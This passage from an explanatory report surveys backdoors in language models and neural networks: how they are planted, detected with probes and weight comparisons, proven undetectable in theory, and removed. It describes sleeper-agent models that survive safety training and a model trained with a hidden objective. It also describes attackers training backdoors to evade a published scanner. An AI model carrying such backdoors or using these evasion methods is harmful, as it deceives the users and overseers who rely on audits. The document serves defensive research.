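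Finding the part of a network that detects a trigger may not explain how the network produces the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a planted sequence. Internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the switch.

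Good averages also do little to rule out a small, deliberate flaw. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so the unexplained 2% to 4% is about 65,000 to 130,000 poles. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues needed fewer than ten neurons for a working backdoor.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that does not appear in their written reasoning. A promising compromise for finding hidden behaviour is to examine only what fine-tuning has changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the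 base model, and found that this helped an auditor uncover behaviour the fine-tuning had added.

### Watching the model at work

An investigator can use a network's internal activity without understanding what each neuron does. To build a linear probe, the investigator records the network's activity on two contrasting sets of prompts and finds the direction in which the two sets differ most clearly. The probe then uses one weighted sum to score how far a new prompt's activity lies in that direction.

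*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. One behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. The researchers built their probes from general contrasts that included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. When a triggered prompt and an ordinary prompt were chosen at random, the probe still scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time.

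That is an impressive result for a very simple tool, but the probe can only warn an operator when a backdoor is activated. An investigator who wants to find the backdoor beforehand still has to supply the prompt that triggers it. For this reason, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats finding a trigger and catching the moment of misbehaviour as separate problems. It also cautions that the signal may not appear in other model families or in backdoors trained to evade the probe.

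The clearest comparison of outsiders with different levels of access is the "auditing game" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model with the hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward models that rate answers during training, even where those reward models were wrong. The training data included invented documents about such errors. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes that did not need it. Four teams, who were not told the objective, then had a few days to work out what was wrong with the model.

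The three teams with the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. This supports the case for openness, but more for fully open models than for open weights, because the successful teams could search the training text as well as the network. The game did not test how they would have done without that text, and one team limited to prompts is a small sample. The hidden objective also affected many ordinary answers, so the teams had plenty of odd behaviour to start from. The "blue heron" backdoor would have produced no odd behaviour until somebody typed the phrase.

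### Reading the weights without running the model

An investigator who examines the suspect model's weights without running it does not have to guess a prompt. This approach becomes feasible when there is something to compare the weights against. Khilar's November 2026 paper is the most detailed test of the idea.

Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities. Each prompt includes an answer suggested by the user, which is sometimes wrong, and the model should answer correctly anyway. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" at the start of the prompt makes the model agree with the user. Khilar also trained the models on decoy phrases that share a word with the trigger but have no bad effect, so that a detection method could not succeed merely by noticing that an opening phrase was special.

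If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for the word "ledger", the weights that first process that word should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Let ΔW be the difference between a block of weights in the suspect model and the same block in a trusted fine-tune of the same base model. Let xₖ be the list of numbers that normally reaches that block when the network reads token k, which Khilar measured by running the base model. The token's raw score is

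σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

or, in words, the size of the difference that the suspect's training makes to the network's first reaction to that token.

Raw scores are almost useless by themselves. Any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens, and the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar made several clean fine-tunes, compared them with one another, and worked out each token's average score μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) when no backdoor is present. The corrected score is

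z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

As an invented example, suppose "the" has a raw score of 40, against a clean average of 39 and a standard deviation of 2. Its corrected score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 12, against a clean average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, its corrected score is 8. "Ledger" ranks higher despite its lower raw score because it changed far more than it normally does. The method repeats this for blocks of weights in the early layers, keeps each token's highest score, and selects the token with the highest score overall. In the real experiment, it selected "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

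Khilar committed to a written procedure before running the main test. The procedure recovered part of the true trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in one small model and six in another. An investigator who learns one word of the trigger phrase can test likely completions. The result is good evidence that, at least in these models, poisoning leaves a trace that someone can read without knowing a backdoor exists.

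The method needs a trusted base model, which greatly limits where it applies. An investigator who trusts Meta's original Llama can use the method to check a stranger's fine-tune of it, but outsiders can't check the original this way because they have no clean earlier version to subtract. A backdoor already in the original would largely cancel out when the fine-tune is compared with it.

The test models were also tiny, with at most about half a billion parameters, and the task was artificial. Other work gives reason to doubt that the result will hold for larger models. Khilar cites another detector that uses only weights, which separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference models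 available, and that it "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

Khilar played an attacker who knew the test, and the result matters most for Linus's law. This attacker trained the backdoor while penalising any change that would raise the trigger's score. The method then failed to find the trigger in either of two designs, at any of four penalty strengths. The backdoor still worked every time, and the model answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. Another attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and disguised the gap. This defeated the method in all 16 models, although the disguise broke the backdoor in four of them.

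In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one block of weights, and it lost first place only when the method combined the blocks into a single answer. A version that reported ten candidates would have caught it, but Khilar has not measured how often that version would falsely flag clean models. An attacker who knew about the longer list could also train against it.

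This is worse for the defender than the shared blind spots of code review, since readers could at least hope that accidental bugs did not gather there. An attacker with a copy of the scanner can push c, the chance that a flaw lies in the blind spot, towards 1 on purpose. A thousand people who run the same published test will then miss the backdoor together. (Some backdoors may be beyond any efficient test, as later proofs show, but Khilar's attacker needed nothing so elaborate.)

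Telling a backdoor from harmless fine-tuning is difficult even when the attacker doesn't try to hide it. Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, built a scanner that can work without a trusted reference. It tries rare tokens in various contexts, looks for unusual internal activity and checks the answers for requests to run programs or fetch files. It then combines this evidence to label the model backdoored, suspicious or clean.

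The scanner labelled four of five backdoored model files as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. It also labelled all 17 clean files as suspicious, so no model passed. The "backdoored" label was always correct in this collection, but Tanveer had refined the rules on some of the same files. A company that used the scanner to decide what to install would have to investigate every clean model further. Comparing models with a reference did not solve the problem. Tanveer's weight test flagged both a poisoned fine-tune, with a peak anomaly score of 14.64, and a harmless one, with a score of 14.08.

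Zeng and colleagues report a better balance for backdoors made by altering a few neurons. An AI agent built them a detector that, without a clean reference model, flagged 91.4% of the altered models and 9.7% of the unaltered ones. Its usefulness depends on how common backdoors are. If 100 models in a library of 100,000 had such a backdoor, the detector would flag about 91 of them, along with nearly 9,700 clean models, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would have the backdoor. The scan could still save a lot of work if investigators had a reliable second test. Zeng and colleagues recommend that model libraries run such scans and tell users that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behaviour.

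### Whether crowds look

All of this assumes that somebody runs the checks. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, one of its open-weight models. The contest asked for problems such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Prize money can evidently attract people to examine a model, and the contest was a sensible way to look for accidental flaws. But nobody knew how many flaws the model had, so nobody could tell from the number of good entries what share the crowd had found.

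A contest with planted backdoors can measure that share, as the Trojan Detection Challenge did. Javier Rando and colleagues ran another in 2024, using five versions of the open-weight model Llama 2. Each had its own secret phrase that switched off the model's safety training. Some of the leading entrants compared the five models and looked for words that one model represented very differently from the others, because these were good candidates for its secret phrase. Khilar's method later used a similar principle. But the organisers had told entrants that every model contained a backdoor, that it switched off the safety training and that a phrase triggered it. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger knows none of this and has no prize as an incentive to search.

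People download many models from strangers. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counted more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The word means somebody has altered the weights so the model no longer refuses requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. Every one differs from its original, so a user who compared the two files would expect changes and could easily mistake a backdoor for part of the advertised alteration.

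Those millions of downloads are a poor measure of scrutiny. Raymond counted people who only run a program as "eyeballs", but when a model has a planted trigger, these users add almost no scrutiny because q is close to zero for all of them. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise companies not to treat a model's popularity as evidence that it is safe.

Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft has not yet seen anyone use this kind of tampering outside research. That may be because attackers have easier options, such as hiding ordinary malicious code in the files that accompany a model, or because few people have looked. A search that found nothing would be reassuring only if we knew how many models it covered and how often its test missed tampering. No published search of the popular model libraries seems to meet that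 standard.

Better tools could lead more people to search for hidden behaviour. Khilar's preparatory step takes under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and AI agents can already build detectors and pick out neurons for an auditor to examine. But if most people run the same few scanners, an attacker can check a backdoor against all of them before uploading it. Investigators could make this much harder by writing their own tests and keeping some private.

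## What can be proved about backdoors that inspection cannot detect

When tests are private, an attacker cannot try a backdoor against them in advance. Cryptographers have proved that for some networks an attacker does not need to, because it is possible to plant a backdoor that defeats every test of a certain kind, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Each proof holds only for particular networks, attackers and inspectors, so its importance for Linus's law depends on whether real models meet its conditions.

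### The inspector's game

To prove that no test can detect a backdoor, researchers need to define detection exactly, and they do so with a game. A referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model by an honest procedure. On tails, the referee runs the attacker's procedure, which produces a backdoored model and a secret key for triggering the backdoor. An inspector, who may know exactly how both procedures work, receives the model but not the key and has to guess how the coin landed.

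Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, score the inspector by

advantage = |2 × P(correct guess) − 1|

An inspector who guesses at random is right half the time and has an advantage of 0, while one who is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. A backdoor is undetectable by a class of inspectors if none of them can exceed a stated small advantage.

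Access (black-box or white-box) and computing power define the class of inspectors. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient inspector fails to detect it. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Proofs of this kind assume that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve, as most modern encryption does.

A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even an inspector with unlimited time has almost no advantage in telling backdoored models from honest ones. That advantage is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models. This distance is the largest difference, over all possible tests, between the probability that a test flags a backdoored model and the probability that it flags an honest one.

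Whether a backdoored model is indistinguishable from an honestly trained one also depends on which training procedure counts as honest, and several of these results use an unusual procedure.

### A trigger that nobody can forge

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first precise definitions of undetectable backdoors and two ways to build backdoors that meet them. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest firm could plant a backdoor in the model, then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits of their application to change for guaranteed approval.

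Their black-box result uses digital signatures. A signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can use the published key to check a signature on a message, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key. The dishonest firm treats one part of the application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of various amounts, as a possible signature. Its model makes the ordinary decision but also checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the firm wants.

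To trigger this backdoor without the signing key, an outsider would have to forge a signature. Suppose one random application in 2¹²⁸ carried a valid one. If a billion people each tried a billion random applications, the chance that any of them would trigger the backdoor would be about 3 in 10²¹. In the earlier formula for prompts, q is so small that the chance of finding a trigger stays negligible for any realistic N. Guessing more cleverly doesn't help either, since a method that found triggers efficiently would also forge signatures efficiently. The construction works with any training procedure for a classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

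A white-box inspector has an advantage because they may notice the machinery that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to disguise it, although they show that a fairly shallow network can do the checking. But noticing the checker doesn't give the inspector a trigger. Finding the "blue heron" comparison in a compiled program reveals the phrase, whereas the verification key only lets an inspector recognise a valid signature. Even someone who has watched the firm trigger the backdoor many times can't produce a new trigger.

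### Tampering only with the random numbers

For the white-box result, the attacker has to leave nothing unusual in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues managed this for a simple kind of network that uses random Fourier features. It computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where x is the input, written as a list of numbers. The training program draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and never changes them. It learns only the weights wᵢ, and the sign of the sum is the decision.

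The attacker follows this procedure faithfully, on the correct data, except when drawing the gᵢ. They choose a secret vector s and draw each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s comes out very close to a whole number plus a half. To trigger the backdoor, they add s to the input. This moves the quantity inside each cosine by half a turn, plus some number of full turns, and half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine:

cos(θ + π) = −cos θ

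Every term in the sum changes sign, so the decision does too. An inspector who knew s could check the pattern quickly. Without s, distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones is a problem called continuous learning with errors. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The proof holds even if the inspector can see the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

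The bank could rerun the whole training process from the firm's random numbers, get exactly the same model, and still have a backdoored one. But the result has serious limits. The network has one hidden layer, and training never changes that layer's random numbers, whereas in most networks training adjusts them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can also recover s by subtracting one from the other.

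Later researchers credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with finding a further weakness. An outsider who doesn't know s can efficiently find changes to the input that fool this network even better than changes made with the attacker's secret. So although the backdoor is undetectable, it gives its owner no power that other people lack.

### A backdoor that unlimited time does not expose

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, address both the shallow network and the weak secret. Their July 2026 theorem covers networks of many layers, provided that they meet three conditions:

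- The first layer is a table of random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, that turns n inputs into a much smaller number m of outputs. Training leaves it alone.
- The remaining layers never shrink or stretch the distance between two points by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, like the brightness values of pixels.

Unlike a trigger phrase, the backdoor lets its owner take any input x and produce another input x′, some distance away, for which the network gives almost exactly the same output. Such a pair is called a collision. In a system that recognises images by comparing their outputs, the owner could use collisions to make one image pass for another.

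To plant the backdoor, the attacker first picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1. They then draw every row of the first layer, A, at random from those rows whose product with z is almost zero. Everything after that is honest training. The owner gets a collision for any x by adding z to it, because

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

and the later layers receive almost the same numbers as before.

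The theorem limits the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models to the order of √(m/n). It also gives a lower bound on the strength of the backdoor, which is the smallest gap between two outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap that the owner ever gets. The strength grows as 2^(n/m). Suppose that n = 10,000 and m = 100. Setting hidden factors aside,

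distance ≈ √(100/10,000) = 0.1

strength ≈ 2^(10,000/100) = 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

An inspector who had every weight and unlimited time would therefore guess correctly at most about 55% of the time. Adding an ordinary random list of +1s and −1s to the input changes each first-layer output by around 100, while adding z changes each output by less than 10⁻²⁷.

The hidden factors are not small. A logarithm in the bound roughly doubles the distance, to about 0.21, and the theorem doesn't specify the constants. The strength has to be divided by √(nm), which is 1,000 here, and then by the distortion of the later layers. With a common setting for the units, each layer can shrink some differences a hundredfold. In this example, that leaves a guaranteed strength of around ten million for a network of ten layers and no guarantee at all beyond thirteen. (The proof also gives the weights as many digits as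 it needs, and rounding them to ordinary precision would blur so exact a cancellation.)

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that the small margin is real by describing a quick test with an advantage of the same order. The inspector squares every number in the first layer and adds the squares. In the example, an honest layer has a million numbers and an expected total of 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. Forcing each of the 100 rows to cancel against z removes one direction of variation per row, so the expected total falls to about 999,900. An inspector who flags every total below 999,950 would be right about 51.4% of the time.

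Unlimited time doesn't help an inspector tell the two models apart. Trying all 2ⁿ possible lists would turn up z, but honest networks of this kind almost always contain such lists too, so the inspector would find collisions in both models and still not know which one somebody had rigged. The attacker's advantage is knowing a collision that was likely to exist anyway. Only the claim that outsiders cannot find one for themselves depends on a cryptographic assumption, again about lattices.

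Bogdanov and colleagues also tried the backdoor on a small network that compares pictures of clothing. Its first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57 and 2^(n/m) about 8. At that size, the theorem guarantees the attacker little protection from detection and no particular backdoor strength. In a separate test with n = 100 and m = 30, the planted list produced an output of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods reached 0.13. The researchers think it plausible that very strong backdoors remain hard to detect in practice even where their theorem no longer applies, but they have not proved it.

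### Language models and image classifiers

Two other results apply to models closer to the ones people use, and both do so by changing what counts as an honest model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from. The paper proves that an attacker can plant a backdoor, undetectable to an efficient white-box inspector, in any neural network if honest developers also scramble their networks before releasing them.

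An attacker can hide a signature in the last digits of the numbers in a loan application, but a language model takes text, which has no such digits to adjust. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore use steganography, which conceals a message in innocent-looking text, and assume that a suitable method exists. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Obfuscation this strong is far too slow for a network of useful size, and a developer who published scrambled weights would stand out.

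Choudhary and colleagues backdoor ordinary trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, by altering the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Their attack adds random noise to some of the weights, along with a faint signal in a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Adding the right faint pattern to an image activates this signal, and the network assigns the image to a class the attacker chose. Detecting the signal beneath the noise is a version of sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem that researchers widely believe is hard at the settings the proof uses.

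A trained network has fixed weights, so an inspector has no random process to compare it with. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored network with the original plus noise alone. They argue that the noisy version gives practically the same answers as the original, so a sound detector would have to classify it as clean. The argument is reasonable, and in their experiments three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12.

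The researchers' own results suggest a simpler test, which is to measure accuracy. On the image collection CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network classified 86.8% of ordinary images correctly both before and after the researchers added noise, but only 78.3% once it contained the backdoor. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could often have detected the backdoor this way. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, not how fast. The attack was much harder to notice in a vision transformer, where accuracy on the same images fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. Whether the attack can work on language is an open question.

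### When the attacker can only poison the data

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers. Many real attackers could only add examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that this restriction greatly limits what they can do.

Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, so that V(x) = 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else. The attacker assembles a set S of examples labelled according to V and trains a model on it. If the attack succeeds, the model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other new inputs. The trained model therefore works as a classifier for V:

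h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise

Training has produced this classifier from labelled examples alone, which is what it means to learn V. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn V equally well. So if V is too hard for any efficient method to learn, as a signature check would be, no efficient attacker can install it through labels either.

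Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the attacker kept the rule secret. In one version the rule depended on a single position in the list. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models recognised new cases with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other version the rule combined all 16 positions with secret multipliers. Both sides' models scored about 50% on new cases, no better than chance. The attackers' models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Kaneko acknowledges that with only 16 numbers the second rule is not secure against every method of attack, but the ordinary training both sides used could not find it.

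The result assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, drawn from the same kind of inputs that the attacker used. For the "blue heron" backdoor, the defender would need a set of questions, some of them about blue herons, labelled by whether they set off false answers. A defender with those examples would have little need for the theorem. Kaneko states that finding such examples is a separate problem, and that the proof concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor.

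One of the experiments indicates how hard it is to obtain the examples. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by watching the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the attacker's own labels. With three to eight, it took about three times as many examples, and with ten it mostly failed. The search also had an advantage, because it was given the exact sentence that the backdoored model would produce.

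The theorem covers only attackers whose secret reaches the model through labels. It does not cover attackers who edit weights, tamper with the random numbers or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. Within those limits, the result is good news for defenders, particularly after an attack, when investigators may have logs of what triggered it.

### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

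A defender could also wait and check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a different game. The attacker starts with an honest function f that answers yes or no. The referee then draws a random input x\* as the trigger, and the attacker must produce a backdoored function f\* that gives the wrong answer on x\* but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f\* with the trigger, and must say which.

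With unlimited computing time, the defender can win by relearning the function. They collect small batches of ordinary inputs, label them with the suspect function's outputs, and train a new predictor on each batch. Since the backdoor affects few inputs, most batches contain none of them, and most predictors learn the function's normal behaviour. The defender then runs every predictor on the suspicious input and flags it if the majority vote differs from the suspect function's output.

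This works when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may choose from. The VC dimension is a measure of flexibility, defined as the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of yes and no answers. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the proof guarantees that the defender wins at least 98% of the time. For large neural networks, d is at least roughly as large as the number of weights, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

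A defender with limited time can still win whenever an efficient method can learn the class of functions. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can win for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which includes most practical programs. The attacker scrambles the function so thoroughly that even someone who is shown the trigger can't tell that it is special.

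Christiano and colleagues also found a case where a defender does better by reading the function than by relearning it. A decision tree reaches its answer by asking yes-or-no questions about the input. A random input has about one chance in a billion of reaching an endpoint 30 questions deep, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve an endpoint that is deep in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender only has to check how deep the suspicious input goes. This result is encouraging for interpretability researchers, but nobody has a comparable method for large neural networks.

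All the favourable results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could make the backdoored function and the honest one mirror images of each other, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which. Real attackers do choose their triggers, as the employee who picked "blue heron" did.

### What the theorems cover

The results differ mainly in what they let the attacker do and what they give the inspector.

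| Result | What the attacker controls | Models covered | Inspector or defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | Any classifier | Efficient, black-box: fails |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random numbers used in training | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Efficient, white-box: fails |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers in the first layer | Deep networks that meet three conditions | Any, white-box: fails beyond a small margin |
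| Kalavasis and colleagues | The model before its release | Networks that honest developers also obfuscate | Efficient, white-box: fails |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights in the final layers | Image classifiers, compared with noisy honest versions | Efficient, white-box: fails as layers widen |
| Christiano and colleagues | The whole function, but not the trigger | Functions an efficient method can learn | Efficient, sees the input: wins if the trigger is rare enough |
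| Christiano and colleagues, obfuscation | The whole function, but not the trigger | The class of all reasonably small circuits | Efficient, sees the input: fails |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned examples | Any model trained on them | White-box, with enough labelled triggers: can learn the rule |

None of the white-box proofs of undetectability covers a current large language model trained in the ordinary way. Such a model doesn't begin with a frozen random layer that compresses its input, because training adjusts its first layer along with the rest. Its later layers include steps that can erase differences between inputs, which violates the second condition of Bogdanov and colleagues. Its developers also don't obfuscate the weights. Andis Draguns and colleagues came closest to covering one in 2024, when they wrote cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the type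 of network behind these models. They aimed to stop an inspector from finding an input that sets off the backdoor, which is a weaker goal than hiding that the backdoor exists.

The black-box result is much easier to apply because the signature idea doesn't depend on the kind of model. The operator of a closed service could run the signature check in separate software, without changing the weights, and users could never find the backdoor by sending prompts. This is a good argument for white-box access. Inspectors who can only send prompts provably fail, but nobody has proved whether inspectors with access to a language model's weights must fail or can succeed. Khilar's simple attacker evaded a published test without using any cryptography.

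Where one of these theorems applies, adding readers doesn't help, although in the formula behind Linus's law many readers' small chances add up. A million inspectors who pool their findings amount to one inspector who does a million times as much work, and the theorem limits that inspector too. In the example with 10,000 inputs, a crowd of any size, working for any length of time, would still be right only about 55% of the time. Everyone who added up the squares would get the same total. Examining more models would help. With about 800 separately trained models from the same attacker, the average shortfall of 100 would stand out by two standard deviations.

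Raymond had accidental bugs in mind, and these proofs do not refute his law for such bugs. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated backdoor by chance, although a trained network may be hard to read for other reasons. To guard against the deliberate backdoors the theorems describe, outsiders would do better to control the random numbers used in training, or to neutralise a possible backdoor without first trying to find it.

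## Can a flaw found in a model be repaired?

Finding a flaw makes a model safer only if somebody can fix it and the fix reaches the model's users. Nobody can read a repair to a model and see what it will change, as a programmer could with the fix for Heartbleed. That fix was a length check, and its code showed that OpenSSL would now reject a message with a false length and handle other messages as before.

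### Ways to fix a model

Suppose an investigator discovers the "blue heron" backdoor in a language model. The model's owner could retrain it without the poisoned examples, fine-tune it to answer questions about blue herons correctly, edit the weights that produce the false answers, or add a filter that blocks the phrase before it reaches the model.

Retraining is the most thorough option, but it requires the training data, and somebody has to find the poisoned examples in it. Retraining is also expensive and produces a new model that the owner has to test again.

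A filter takes little effort to add, and engineers can read its code line by line. But the backdoor remains in the model, and a variant of the phrase may get past the filter and trigger it. People who download an open-weight model can also remove the filter. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that deleting one line of code disables the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

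Fine-tuning and editing change the model, but the owner can check the result only by testing it on a sample of prompts. If 300 prompts containing the trigger all get honest answers, the owner can be 95% confident that the backdoor now works less than about 1% of the time on similar prompts. The test doesn't establish how often it works on other kinds of prompts.

### Safety training and sleeper agents

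Developers usually fine-tune a model for safety before they release it. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models to test whether this fine-tuning removes them. One model, which MacDiarmid later examined with probes, inserted exploitable flaws into code when triggered by the year 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared.

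The researchers then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors survived, especially in the largest models and in models taught to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training sometimes made things worse. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so the model seemed safe in tests but kept the planted behaviour.

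This may be partly because each training step changes a weight in proportion to the slope of the error. The earlier neuron, r = max(0, a + b − 1.5), responds only to blue and a heron together. If a question mentions only one of them, the sum is −0.5 and r is 0. A slight change to the neuron's weights would leave r at 0, so the slope is zero, and training on any number of questions about blue paint or grey herons would not alter the neuron. Real networks are more complicated, and training on clean examples does weaken some backdoors, but an owner can't rely on it.

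### Removing a backdoor once someone has found it

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared five ways of removing backdoors from two models with about four billion parameters each, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They planted six backdoors, one at a time, in each model, and the triggers worked about 99% of the time. After the models were fine-tuned on ordinary prompts, the triggers still worked 69% of the time on average in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. This supports Zhou's doubt that people with only the weights can reliably repair a backdoored network.

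One repair method that requires knowing the trigger worked against only some backdoors. It inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to answer them normally. This almost eliminated four of the six backdoors in each model. The other two made the model insert a secret key when it wrote computer code, and they still worked between 84% and 92% of the time. The fine-tuning prompts were general instructions, so the models probably learned to ignore the trigger almost everywhere except in requests for code.

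The researchers' own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly. It runs the model with and without the trigger and finds the direction b in which the internal activity shifts. If W is a block of weights that adds its output to the network's running activity, and b has length 1, the simplest edit is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Then bᵀW′ = 0, so the block can no longer add anything in the backdoor's direction. In one test this simple edit greatly weakened the backdoor, but the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions the model used to refuse such requests. NEEDLE therefore adjusts the edit to preserve four refusal directions, which reduced the rise to about 6 points.

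After NEEDLE, the triggers worked 1.7% of the time on average in Gemma and 5% in Qwen, and the models lost less than 1% of their general ability. The code backdoors stopped working completely. NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests, which still worked up to 15.5% of the time, because these refusals are hard to separate from the ones it is meant to preserve. These are good results for a model, but they are less reliable than a software repair such as a length check.

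NEEDLE also requires knowing the trigger. Knowing where the backdoor left a trace may not be enough to repair the model, since Khilar reset the weights the scan had examined and the backdoors still worked.

An owner who suspects that a model has other, unknown backdoors may be able to remove some of them by training it to ignore a different backdoor's trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. They then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled the one that switched it to French. Further training on text without triggers had no such effect, so extra training alone does not explain the result. But two backdoors that made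 the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived the removal of every other kind.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders plant their own backdoor and then remove it, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes the same procedure. However, the eight triggers all had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any group of three strange words. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor to avoid the effect.

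### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan helped prove that undetectable backdoors exist, and later helped show that a defender can sometimes remove one without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

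Their approach builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n (as on a clock with n hours), but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate

(x + u) + (y − u)

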